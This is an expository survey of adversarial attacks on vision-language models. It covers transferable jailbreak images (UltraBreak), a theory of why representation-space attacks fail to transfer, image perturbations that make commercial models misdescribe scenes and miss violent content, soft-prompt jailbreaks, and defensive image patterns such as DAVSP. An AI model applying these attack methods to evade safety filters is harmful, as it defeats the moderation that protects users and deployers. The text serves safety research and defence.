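Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that tighter constraints on the optimisation might produce transferable jailbreaks. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their method, UltraBreak, optimises a single image on a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B. During the search it randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, to discourage fragile pixel patterns. It rewards any output close in meaning to a compliant answer, whereas earlier attacks rewarded one exact sequence of words. It also adds text to each request to push the model towards complying.

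None of the models in the next table was the surrogate. The open models are Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, and the commercial ones are GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Harmful requests | Models | Success without an attack | Success with UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Five open | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Five open | 35.1% | 58.5% |
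| AdvBench | Five open | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| A mixed set without the most harmful requests | Three commercial | 20.0% | 32.3% |

AdvBench gives the clearer evidence, because the models refused nearly all of its requests until the attack. The 71.1% on SafeBench looks like the strongest result, but the models already complied with two in five of those requests before the attack.

The added text accounts for part of the effect. Cui and colleagues also ran the attack without its image on four of the open models, with these results on AdvBench:

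| Model | No attack | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6 the text accounts for almost all of the rise, and on SafeBench the image lowers that model's rate from 92.1% to 88.3%. On the other three models the image clearly accounts for most of the rise, so the jailbreak image does transfer to models from two developers.

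The evidence on commercial models is weaker. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the rise on Claude 3 Haiku from 6% to 16% means five more successes. The comparison without the image covered only open models, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the text. All three commercial models were also small, cheap versions. Within the Qwen family, the attack generally worked less well on larger targets and better with a larger surrogate.

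UltraBreak is consistent with the earlier failures, because ordinary optimisation still produces images that fit one model, and it took deliberate constraints to make them transfer. When Cui and colleagues removed the constraints on the image, its success on the surrogate stayed high, but its average success on the other models fell to about 30% on AdvBench, only a few points above the added text alone. An older method that optimises an image and a text suffix together succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on the surrogate but only 20.0% on the other models, which was below their rate with no attack.

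### Why an attack can fail on a network that gives identical answers

Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and altered pictures often transfer between image classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why image jailbreaks mostly do not transfer. It distinguishes data-space attacks, which change the input that every model receives, from representation-space attacks, which change the vectors that one model computes from its input.

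Their argument starts from a simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the network's representation of the input x, a vector of H numbers, and w is a vector of weights that turns the representation into a single output. Now take a second network with

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)  and  w̃ = Qᵀw

where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. Its output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), because Q cancels. The two networks therefore give the same answer to every possible input, but they write their internal vectors in different coordinates. They resemble two maps of one town printed with north in different directions. "Go to the station" works with either map, while "go two centimetres up the page" leads to different places.

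If an attacker adds δ to the input x, both networks output w · φ(x + δ), so the attack does exactly the same harm to each, whatever x and δ are.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output changes by

w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two changes are equal only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. For this to hold for any δ the attacker picks, Q must satisfy wᵀQ = wᵀ. This means the two networks' coordinates have to line up along the direction that determines the output.

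The next step is to work out how much of the effect survives when they do not line up. An attacker who may add a vector of length at most ε does best by pointing it along w, so that δ = εw/‖w‖. The share of the effect that carries over to the second network is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If the angle is 90 degrees nothing carries over, and beyond that the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. When Q is a random rotation or reflection, Qw points in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one. Gupta and colleagues derive that R averages zero, has variance 1/H, and has an expected size of

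E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, the width of the embeddings in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, this gives √(2 / (π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012. The expected size of the transferred effect is about 1.2% of the original, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The chance that |R| is at least t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), so the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

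An attacker who knew Q could correct for it by adding Q⁻¹δ instead of δ. But learning Q requires access to the second network's internals, and someone with that access could attack the network directly.

The argument's claim about data-space attacks is nearly true by definition, because networks that compute the same function must respond identically to the same input. But real models compute functions that are at best similar, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. The derivation shows that an attack on representations *can* fail completely between equivalent models, but only experiments can show whether this happens in practice.

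### Testing the explanation

In the cleanest experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture on the same small pictures, changing only the random seed. They searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign pictures from one class to another. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were optimised on, or slightly worse. Perturbations of the internal layers worked on the networks they were optimised on but mostly failed on others, even when optimised on seven networks together. A different random seed was evidently enough to make the internal coordinates incompatible. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

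Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts as the representation-space attack on language models. They grouped eight models by embedding width (2,048, 4,096 and 5,120) so that a soft prompt made for one model could be inserted into others in its group. Each soft prompt had 80 embeddings, optimised to make the model comply with harmful requests in general. The soft prompts were overwhelmingly ineffective on other models of the same width. However, their success varied widely between five random seeds even on the attacked model, and the researchers say that this limits what they can conclude.

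Text behaves differently from images because each model looks up the words in its own embedding table, which places the attack in that model's embedding space. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two Prismatic VLMs at a time and tested them, without any image, on 14 others. Some suffixes succeeded on every request for some of the new models, but the same suffix could fail completely on others. Text jailbreaks therefore transfer, though unevenly, between models of the kind that had resisted image jailbreaks.

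The theory also predicts that representation-space attacks should transfer when the coordinates do line up. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts made on one regularly worked on the others, often as well as on the original. The average cosine similarity between the internal vectors of any two of these models was above 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way, compared with below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models.

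A similar experiment suggests that the projector stops image jailbreaks from transferring. The researchers skipped the image encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives. These vectors transferred to other VLMs. But when the researchers gave different VLMs the same ordinary pictures, no two projectors produced similar vectors. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that starting the projector's training differently ended transfer altogether.

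### Making commercial models describe the wrong scene

An attacker can make an image for a misdescription attack without using a language model. The attacker picks a source picture, such as a photograph of a dog, and a target picture, such as one of a street market. An optimiser then makes small changes to the source until several public image encoders represent it much as they represent the target. The attacker uploads the altered picture to a commercial model, hoping that its encoder will also represent the picture much as it represents the target.

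Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, an encoder called DINOv2 that learned from images alone, and a small VLM. Their method matches the representations of the two pictures both overall and in smaller regions. It varies the brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the changes still work when the image is prepared in different ways. It changes each colour value by at most 16/255.

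The test used 1,000 pairs of pictures. The commercial model described the altered source and the target in no more than 25 words, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The weakest rival attack in the same test succeeded 0.1% of the time, so unrelated pictures hardly ever reach 0.5 by chance.

| Model | Success rate | Average similarity |
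|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 0.65 |
| Average | 66.7% | 0.54 |

The attack averaged 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.1% over ten commercial models, using a different method and only three surrogates, all versions of CLIP. A single picture altered by this method could mislead several models, and could still do so when the question changed. The altered pictures lowered six models' average accuracy on a test of questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%.

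More reasoning does not reliably protect a model from these images. On GPT-5.5, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. This may be because the error occurs in the image encoder, so all later reasoning starts from the wrong scene.

Simple filters weaken the attack but don't stop it. Jia and colleagues tested six filters on the older commercial models. Saving the picture as a JPEG cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective filter, a network trained to remove such perturbations, cut it to 58.7%. These tests used only 100 pairs of pictures, and the undefended rate on them was well above the 75.0% on the full set, so the drops are more informative than the rates themselves.

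Safety measures that depend on a model seeing a picture correctly can fail when the model misdescribes it. Nie and colleagues tested whether models could detect illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content in pictures. The attack reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models still applied their rules, but to incorrect descriptions in which violent pictures became harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall.

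### One picture or any picture

These attacks compute a new perturbation for every source picture, which suits someone who wants to get one particular picture past a filter. An attacker who wants a single pattern to lay over any picture needs a universal perturbation, which is harder to find.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. For each of 100 target pictures, they optimised one perturbation on 20 source pictures and added it to 30 new ones. They compared their method with FOA-Attack, an earlier version by Jia and colleagues that fits perturbations to particular pictures.

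| Model | FOA-Attack, original pictures | FOA-Attack, new pictures | Universal attack, original pictures | Universal attack, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 85.4% | 3.1% | 75.5% | 56.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

A perturbation tailored to one picture has almost no effect on another. The universal perturbation keeps most of its effect on new pictures, and it works better when optimised on more pictures. On GPT-4o, its success rate on new pictures was 9.0% after optimisation on two pictures, 27.0% with five, 42.3% with ten and 61.7% with 20. The rate was still rising at 20, so more pictures might raise it further.

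Claude 4.5 resisted both attacks, but later Claude models have been less resistant. Nie and colleagues found that FOA-Attack succeeded 50.2% of the time on Claude 4.6, under a stricter standard for success.

### What counts as a success

Lu and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.3 as a success, while Jia and colleagues required at least 0.5, so the figures in the last table are not comparable with the 66.7% and 77.1% above. On GPT-4o, the universal attack had an average similarity of only 0.27 on new pictures, and 61.7% of them scored above 0.3. Together, these figures imply that no more than about 45% can have reached 0.5.

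Keyword counts show the same sensitivity. People had assigned three keywords to each target picture. GPT-4o's description of the altered picture contained at least one of them 52.0% of the time, at least two 34.5% of the time, and all three 9.9% of the time. So the universal attack often gets part of the target into the description but rarely the whole scene.

A stricter threshold would lower the headline rates for tailored perturbations too. In the August 2026 tests by Jia and colleagues, 66.7% of the descriptions reached a similarity of 0.5 and the average was 0.54. Given those figures, at most about 52% could have reached 0.9, and the true share is probably well below that. The right threshold depends on the harm. A moderation filter fails if the model overlooks the violence, whatever it reports instead, but an attacker who wants the model to report a specific false scene needs a close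 match.

Research groups get different results even when they use the same threshold. M-Attack-V2, a rival method, had a success rate on GPT-5.4 of 38.3% in tests by Jia and colleagues and 46.5% in tests by Nie and colleagues, who used different surrogates for it. A difference of several points between attacks in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

### Do shared features explain the difference?

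Altered images now regularly cause commercial models to misdescribe them, which seems at first to contradict the explanation by Gupta and colleagues. They class image attacks on VLMs as representation-space attacks, because the language model receives images only as vectors from the projector, and they expect such attacks not to transfer.

Their algebra suggests how these images could work on a model they were not optimised on. Suppose that the surrogate's encoder computes φ and the commercial model's encoder computes Q⁻¹φ. If the optimiser makes φ(x + δ) equal to φ(t), where t is the target picture, then Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) equals Q⁻¹φ(t) for every Q. The commercial encoder therefore also represents the altered picture as the target, in its own coordinates, and the rest of the model can already describe that representation. Because the attacker specifies the goal as a picture, the two encoders must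 respond to the same visual features but don't need to share coordinates.

There is some evidence that they do. Nie and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP with the encoders of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of pictures as similar. Some of the later layers matched well, often better than the final layers that earlier attacks had used. Nie and colleagues designed their attack to use these better-matched layers, and it outperformed the earlier ones. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, similarly attribute transfer to a "visual focus" that models share. Their attack, also optimised on CLIP alone, beat earlier methods on five of six open VLMs, whose encoders came from several separately trained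 families. But nobody outside the companies can run such comparisons on the encoders of GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, so for commercial models the shared features are only inferred from the attack's success.

CKA ignores rotations, so it cannot show whether two models use the same coordinates. Gupta and colleagues found pairs of independent language models with CKA scores as high as 0.99, although the cosine similarity between their vectors stayed below 0.05. Such models organise information in much the same way but use different coordinates. That similarity is enough for an attack that works through shared features to transfer between models, but it does not help a soft prompt transfer. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that representations will converge as models grow, so that one attack on representations might work on many models. Soft prompts would need more than the kind of convergence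 that CKA measures.

The theorem alone does not explain why jailbreak images fail to transfer even though they too consist of pixels, since two VLMs that computed the same function would be jailbroken by the same image. The likelier reason is that VLMs respond similarly to ordinary pictures because they are trained to describe them correctly, while nothing in training makes them respond similarly to strange patterns that resemble no picture. In a misdescription attack, the image is optimised towards a representation that ordinary pictures produce in every model, whereas a jailbreak image has no such target, so an unconstrained search can find an odd response specific to one combination of projector and language model.

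UltraBreak gives this account some support. Without its constraints, the optimised image had no visible structure and transferred poorly. Adding the constraints produced shapes resembling letters and improved transfer. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer because many VLMs learn to read text in pictures. They did not test whether the shapes cause the models to comply. If the shapes do, jailbreak images could become more transferable as attackers learn to build them from features that most encoders recognise.

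## Can a deployer make a model safer by adding an optimised image?

An optimised image can make a model considerably safer if the deployer optimises it on that model. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a trained border around each picture raised the share of harmful requests that the model resisted from 43.0% to 84.2% on one test. On three models not used in the training, the same border added at most three percentage points to what a written safety prompt had already achieved. These defences can also make a model worse at harmless tasks, and one halved a model's score.

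Deployers have a reason to defend images as well as text, because an attacker can write a harmful request inside an image, where a text-only filter can't detect it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested one such filter on 100 harmful requests, and it blocked all of them as text but none when the same words were in images. A filter that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 in either form, but it is a second model that has to run on every request. A visual safety prompt takes less computation, because the deployer optimises one pattern in advance and adds it to every incoming image.

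### Training the pattern

The most direct design reverses an attack. Qi and colleagues had made jailbreak images by raising the probability of harmful sentences. Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UNIGUARD*, took an image a made by that method and searched for noise δ that would lower the probability of such sentences once added to it. They minimised

Σ log p(cᵢ | a + δ)

where the cᵢ are 574 harmful strings. This is the attacker's objective with the sign changed. The deployer then adds the same noise to every picture that users send, including harmless ones, so a limit on δ has to keep the pictures recognisable. Oh and colleagues tried limits of 16, 32 and 64 steps out of 255 for each colour value. Their system, UniGuard, also appends some text to the user's message. This is either a short string found by a gradient-guided token search or the plain sentence "DO NOT include harmful content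 in your response".

UniGuard's noise has no message of its own. In ESIII (short for "embedding security instructions into images"), Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, tried to give the pattern one. They started from a blank image and adjusted it until the model, when asked to describe it, replied with safety instructions. The image d minimises

Σ −log p(sⱼ | t, d)

where t is the request for a description and each sⱼ is an instruction such as "Safety takes the highest priority". The deployer adds d to the user's picture, pixel by pixel, and puts the written instructions in front of the user's text.

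The image is optimised to make the model *recite* an instruction when the image appears alone, but the deployer wants the model to *follow* the instruction when the image is mixed into a photograph and the user is asking about something else, so it isn't obvious that this should work. The results suggest that some of the effect carries over, and that the choice of instructions matters. On the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, attacks succeeded 5% of the time with the set of instructions that Hao and colleagues chose, and between 10% and 35% of the time with six alternative sets.

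Both designs lay the pattern over the picture, so a stronger pattern hides more of what the user wants the model to see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DAVSP*, avoided this by shrinking the picture and training a border around it. In symbols,

x′ = S(x) + B(δ)

Here S shrinks the user's picture x and centres it inside an empty border 30 pixels wide, and B fills the border with the trained pixels δ. If the finished image is 336 by 336 pixels, LLaVA-1.5's input size, the picture takes up about two-thirds of the area and the border has 110,160 adjustable values. These values don't need to stay small, because the border covers none of the picture.

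DAVSP also differs in where its training signal comes from. Zhang, Li and colleagues first found a "harmfulness vector" v, a direction in the activations of one middle layer along which harmful queries separate from harmless ones. If h(x) is the activation for a query x, its score is

s(x) = v · h(x)

Training uses two thresholds, μ₊ for harmful queries and μ₋ for harmless ones. In outline, the loss is

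max(0, μ₊ − s(x)) for a harmful query

max(0, s(x) − μ₋) for a harmless query

A harmful query adds to the loss only while its score is below μ₊, and a harmless query only while its score is above μ₋. The optimiser therefore adjusts the border until harmful queries register clearly as harmful and harmless ones do not. A second loss term is computed on the model's output.

The harmfulness vector is a steering vector, and Zhang, Li and colleagues also used it as one. In a separate experiment without the border, they edited the activations directly. For any query that scored below μ₊, they set

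h′ = h + (μ₊ − s(x))v

which raises the score exactly to μ₊ when v has length one. On FigStep, a set of harmful requests typed into pictures, this raised resistance from 43.0% to 70.4%. Pushing scores down instead cut resistance on MM-SafetyBench from 90.1% to 73.7%. The direction therefore influences refusal as well as being correlated with it, which makes it a sensible target for training. The VISOR images of Phute and Balakrishnan also imitated a steering vector through the pixels, but they aimed at the same shift for every prompt. DAVSP trains its border to move harmful and harmless queries apart, which is closer to what a deployer needs.

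### Does the protection come from the image or the text?

All three defences combine a pattern with written text, and the model has some safety training of its own, so a high refusal rate isn't enough to tell which of these caused the refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues give an example with safety filters. Given 100 harmful requests as pictures, a system with an image-reading filter refused all of them, and a system with a text-only filter refused 91. The image-reading filter produced 99 of the first system's refusals, but all 91 of the second system's refusals came from the model behind the filter.

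Researchers can count a filter's refusals separately from the model's because the filter replies with a fixed message. A border or a layer of noise adds no identifiable text to the answer, so its contribution can only be measured by running the system with parts removed.

UniGuard's optimised noise does poorly in this comparison. Oh and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with images made using Qi and colleagues' method, paired with text meant to elicit abusive continuations.

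| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Plain sentence only | 67.4% |
| Optimised text only | 56.2% |
| Optimised noise only, up to 64/255 | 38.8% |
| Slight blur only | 39.0% |
| Image compression only | 37.7% |
| Optimised noise and plain sentence | 25.7% |
| Optimised noise and optimised text | 25.2% |

On its own, the noise did no better than blurring or compressing the picture, neither of which needs training. It may work mostly as they do, by disrupting the attacker's delicate pattern. Noise and text together did much better than either alone, but Oh and colleagues did not test the obvious comparison, a blur combined with the plain sentence. Their measure is also narrow, because it counted an attack as successful only if an automatic scorer rated the answer as abusive, threatening or sexually explicit. A polite answer to a dangerous request would have counted as safe.

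ESIII's image seems to do more than disrupt delicate attack patterns. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, attacks from MM-SafetyBench succeeded 78.3% of the time with no defence, 67.3% with the written instructions alone, 10.5% with the image alone and 5.2% with both. The harmful content in this benchmark is visible in ordinary pictures, so these attacks don't depend on such patterns. The overlay probably didn't make the pictures too hard to read either, because the model's score for reading text in images stayed about the same, at 31.5 compared with 31.0.

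The written instructions were a weak baseline, though. AdaShield, a text-only defence, cut attack success on the same benchmark to 12.8%, close to what ESIII's image achieved alone, but it did so partly by refusing harmless requests. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 95.6% of harmless requests with no defence, 91.4% with ESIII and 66.1% with AdaShield. Qwen-VL-Chat accepted 97.3% with ESIII and 36.7% with AdaShield. A model can apparently tell harmful requests from harmless ones better with an optimised image than with at least one well-known safety prompt, which is a better argument for using an image than the attack success rate.

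DAVSP's border makes the largest measured difference, at least on the model used to train it. Zhang, Li and colleagues paired it with a fixed, handwritten prompt from AdaShield. On FigStep, that prompt alone raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's resistance from 43.0% to 44.2%, and adding the border raised it to 84.2%. The training examples came from other datasets, so the border's effect generalised beyond them, although MM-SafetyBench, which supplied the harmful examples, also includes pictures with text typed into them.

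Zhang, Li and colleagues then tried replacing the border with noise laid over the picture and removing the training signal from the activations, both separately and together. The last column gives results on MME, a large test of perception and reasoning about harmless pictures.

| Pattern | Training signal | FigStep resisted | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Output only | 59.2% | 1,522 |
| Noise | Output and activations | 76.2% | 1,516 |
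| Border | Output only | 67.0% | 1,580 |
| Border | Output and activations | 84.2% | 1,602 |

The steering vector from the activations adds 17 points of resistance with either pattern, about twice the 8 points that the border adds. The border also leaves the picture itself unchanged, which is reflected in its higher MME scores.

### The cost to ordinary performance

Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared the three designs on two models. They used the same handwritten prompt throughout, so that only the patterns differed. MM-Vet tests a mixture of skills, such as reading, recognition and arithmetic, on harmless pictures.

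| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-13B: FigStep resisted | MM-Vet | MME | Qwen2-VL-7B: FigStep resisted | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 39.2 | 1,818 | 73.6% | 63.2 | 2,288 |
| Prompt only | 44.2% | 38.7 | 1,538 | 96.8% | 61.4 | 2,096 |
| UniGuard | 46.8% | 29.9 | 1,356 | 98.0% | 32.0 | 1,778 |
| ESIII | 70.8% | 37.6 | 1,403 | 98.2% | 55.9 | 1,991 |
| DAVSP | 84.2% | 39.1 | 1,602 | 99.2% | 61.6 | 2,146 |

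With DAVSP, LLaVA's MME score falls by 216 points, or 12%. The score falls even further with the prompt alone, and on both models adding the border recovers some of the lost points. This may be because training on harmless queries offsets some of the prompt's excess caution. Nearly all of LLaVA's loss with DAVSP is in the perception part of MME, which falls from 1,531 to 1,318, while the reasoning part falls from 287 to 284. The totals don't show whether the model misread the pictures or refused to discuss them.

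UniGuard's noise is much more harmful. It cut Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score roughly in half, from 63.2 to 32.0, and its text-reading score from 67.6 to 37.6. The prompt can't be responsible, because the MM-Vet score was still 61.4 with the prompt alone. UniGuard did increase resistance on FigStep, by 1.2 points.

Oh and colleagues had reported a much smaller drop in performance. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a set of questions about pictures fell only from 82.0% to 81.8% with the optimised text, though it fell to 77.2% with the plain sentence. They recommended noise of up to 32/255 as the best compromise and warned that 64/255 may reduce accuracy. But the noise alone left attack success at 53.7% at 32/255, compared with 38.8% at 64/255. A deployer therefore can't assume that one setting will give both the best safety and the best accuracy.

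Results for ESIII also differ between its developers' tests and a competitor's. Hao and colleagues, who developed it, found that it slightly raised LLaVA's MM-Vet score, from 36.8 to 38.1, though they acknowledge that the overlay may hurt performance on tasks that depend on fine detail. Zhang, Li and colleagues, using a different prompt, found a slight fall on MM-Vet and a large one on MME. Both kinds of test are biased, since researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The small performance loss reported for DAVSP also comes from its own developers' tests.

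Shrinking the picture must also lose some detail. On Qwen2-VL, the border lowered the reading score from 65.2 with the prompt alone to 62.2, and the mathematics score from 58.4 to 52.4. A deployer whose users upload scanned contracts or receipts should measure the drop in scores on its own documents before adopting a border.

The deployer can avoid most of the drop in MME score by adding the border only when the model's first answer seems unsafe. Zhang, Li and colleagues combined DAVSP with ECSO, a method in which the model checks its own answer and, if it seems unsafe, tries again with a written description in place of the picture. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, ECSO alone resisted 80.8% of FigStep attacks, with an MME score of 1,821. Adding the border only to the queries that ECSO flagged raised resistance to 86.8% and left the MME score at 1,822. Adding it to every picture raised resistance to 94.2%,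 but the MME score fell to 1,602 again.

On these figures, ECSO alone offers nearly as much protection as DAVSP without reducing accuracy. But in tests by Hao and colleagues, it raised the average response time for a harmless query from 1.8 to 4.1 seconds, while ESIII added only 0.03 seconds. They also found that ECSO hardly helped on MM-SafetyBench, where attack success fell from 78.3% to 73.5%. The case for the border is therefore strongest where a deployer runs its own model and can't accept the delay of a second pass.

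### Using the pattern on another model

A deployer that rents a model through an online interface (API) has to train the border on a different model. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether a border trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B also works on three other models. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful queries the model resisted with no defence, with the written prompt alone, and with both the prompt and the border. The first three tests are versions of MM-SafetyBench that use a generated picture, typed text or both.

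| Model | Picture and text | Picture | Text | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8 / 96.4 / 96.9 | 88.1 / 98.9 / 99.1 | 81.7 / 99.2 / 99.4 | 73.6 / 96.8 / 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 61.0 / 89.7 / 90.1 | 91.5 / 98.9 / 99.1 | 79.9 / 95.1 / 94.5 | 58.0 / 67.4 / 70.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.5 / 98.7 / 99.6 | 82.2 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 59.3 / 99.7 / 100.0 | 44.8 / 99.4 / 100.0 |

The prompt produces nearly all of the improvement in DAVSP's cross-model ability, which the abstract describes as "great". The last figure in each cell is high, but averaged over the 12 comparisons, the prompt adds 25 points and the border adds 0.6. The border's best result is a gain of three points, on DeepSeek-VL with FigStep, and in one case it lowers resistance by half a point.

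In most of these tests the prompt had left little to improve, so even a perfect border could have added only a few points. That doesn't explain the result on DeepSeek-VL, which still complied with about a third of the FigStep requests under the prompt. The border stopped fewer than a tenth of those failures. Qwen2-VL allows a fairer comparison, because Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a border on it. On the version with both picture and text, the prompt alone missed 3.6% of harmful queries. The border trained on Qwen2-VL stopped about three-quarters of these, while the one from LLaVA stopped about an eighth. This is what one would expect if the border works through internal representations that differ between models.

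The written prompt's effect also varies by model. It raised resistance on FigStep from 44.8% to 99.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B but barely changed it on the 13-billion-parameter version. A rate near 100% on every harmful test might also mean that the smaller model had started to refuse almost anything. The transfer results can't rule this out because they include only harmful queries.

UniGuard's results suggest the same. On InstructBLIP, attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time with no defence and 59.4% with the noise and the optimised text, both made for a different model. With the noise and the plain English sentence, the rate fell to 43.8%, probably because of the sentence. UniGuard did better on MiniGPT-4, where both versions cut attack success from 37.2% to about 25%. Hao and colleagues report that ESIII's images also protect models other than the one used to train them, but they transferred the whole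 defence, including its written instructions.

The only evidence for DAVSP on commercial models is two example conversations with GPT-4o, which are too few to establish a success rate. A deployer with only API access should therefore start with a written prompt and count how many harmless requests it blocks. If that isn't enough, a separate filter that reads images is a better-supported next step than a border optimised on another model, and it needs no access to the main model's weights. On Pixtral-12B, Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that such a filter cut the success rate of harmful requests typed into images from 60% to 2%.

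### Attack images made with gradients

FigStep and MM-SafetyBench contain typed text and generated pictures that anyone could make without access to the model. This fits the attacker DAVSP assumes, who can send queries and read answers but can't see the weights or the border. UniGuard makes a similar assumption, since only developers and administrators are supposed to see the final input. This assumption is reasonable for many users of a commercial product, but less safe for a deployer that runs a public model, because only the pattern remains secret.

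Zhang, Li and colleagues ran one test with a stronger attacker, which used LLaVA-1.5-13B's gradients to make adversarial images for 100 queries from MM-SafetyBench. The model resisted 93% of these attacks with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels, both with the written prompt in place. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 12-point advantage could plausibly be anything from 3 to 21 points. The random border was a good control because shrinking and framing a picture may itself disturb an attack.

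The meaning of the 93% depends on whether the attack images were optimised with the border in place. In an earlier version of the test, with 82 images, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised the images without the border. The first version of *DAVSP* says they did this together with the written prompt but "without any visual modifications". The model resisted 80 of the 82 with the trained border, compared with 75 for the baseline. The published account of the larger test mentions access to the model's weights but not optimising the images with the border in place. The evidence therefore shows that the border helps against images made for the bare model, but not that it would work against an attacker who knew its pixels, and many kinds of defence have failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

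The same caution applies to ESIII's result on adversarial images, where attack success on LLaVA fell from 62.0% to 1.4%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the overlay disrupts the attacker's pattern, which is plausible if the attacker optimised that pattern without the overlay. An attacker who obtained the defensive image could subtract it from the attack image before uploading, and the deployer's addition would then restore most of the original attack. UniGuard's noise has the same weakness. An attacker can't cancel DAVSP's border this way, because the deployer controls those pixels, but could optimise a picture to work inside the border.

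## Do soft prompts protect a model as well as they attack it?

An attacker can use a soft prompt on any copy of an open model, but a defensive soft prompt protects only copies whose operators keep it in place. Tests published in October 2026 included three open models that usually refuse harmful requests. Soft prompts raised their average rate of harmful answers from 12% to 76%. As a defence, five learned embeddings cut the success rate of hand-written prompt injections from 27% to 0.24%, about as low as retraining the model achieves. When the attacker knew the embeddings and optimised the wording of the injection, 48.8% of attacks still succeeded.

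### Attacks on open models

In early 2024 most research on jailbreaks dealt with text, because users of commercial chatbots could send little else. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) instead considers an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer. This attacker can put any numbers into the embedding sequence, and no provider can monitor the requests or close the account.

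The attack adds a few embeddings, a, to the end of an embedded request eᵢ and searches for values that minimise

(1/N) Σ L(f([eᵢ; a]), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and yᵢ is a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is a guide". The search produces an attack specific to one request if N = 1, and a universal attack if it uses many requests. It doesn't require the embeddings to stay close to real words. Schwinn and colleagues left the request's own embeddings unchanged because they feared that altering them would spoil the answers, but *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) later adjusted them directly and found that it did not.

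Schwinn and colleagues attacked single requests on four models, including Llama 2, and got past refusal almost every time on each. The attacks took nine optimisation steps on average to produce a compliant opening and were about 10,000 times faster than comparable text attacks. But the criterion for success was lenient. A request counted as broken if any attempt during the optimisation produced a reply without a stock refusal phrase, even if the reply was nonsense. When only the first reply with the intended opening counted, the success rate on Llama 2 was as low as 68.5%.

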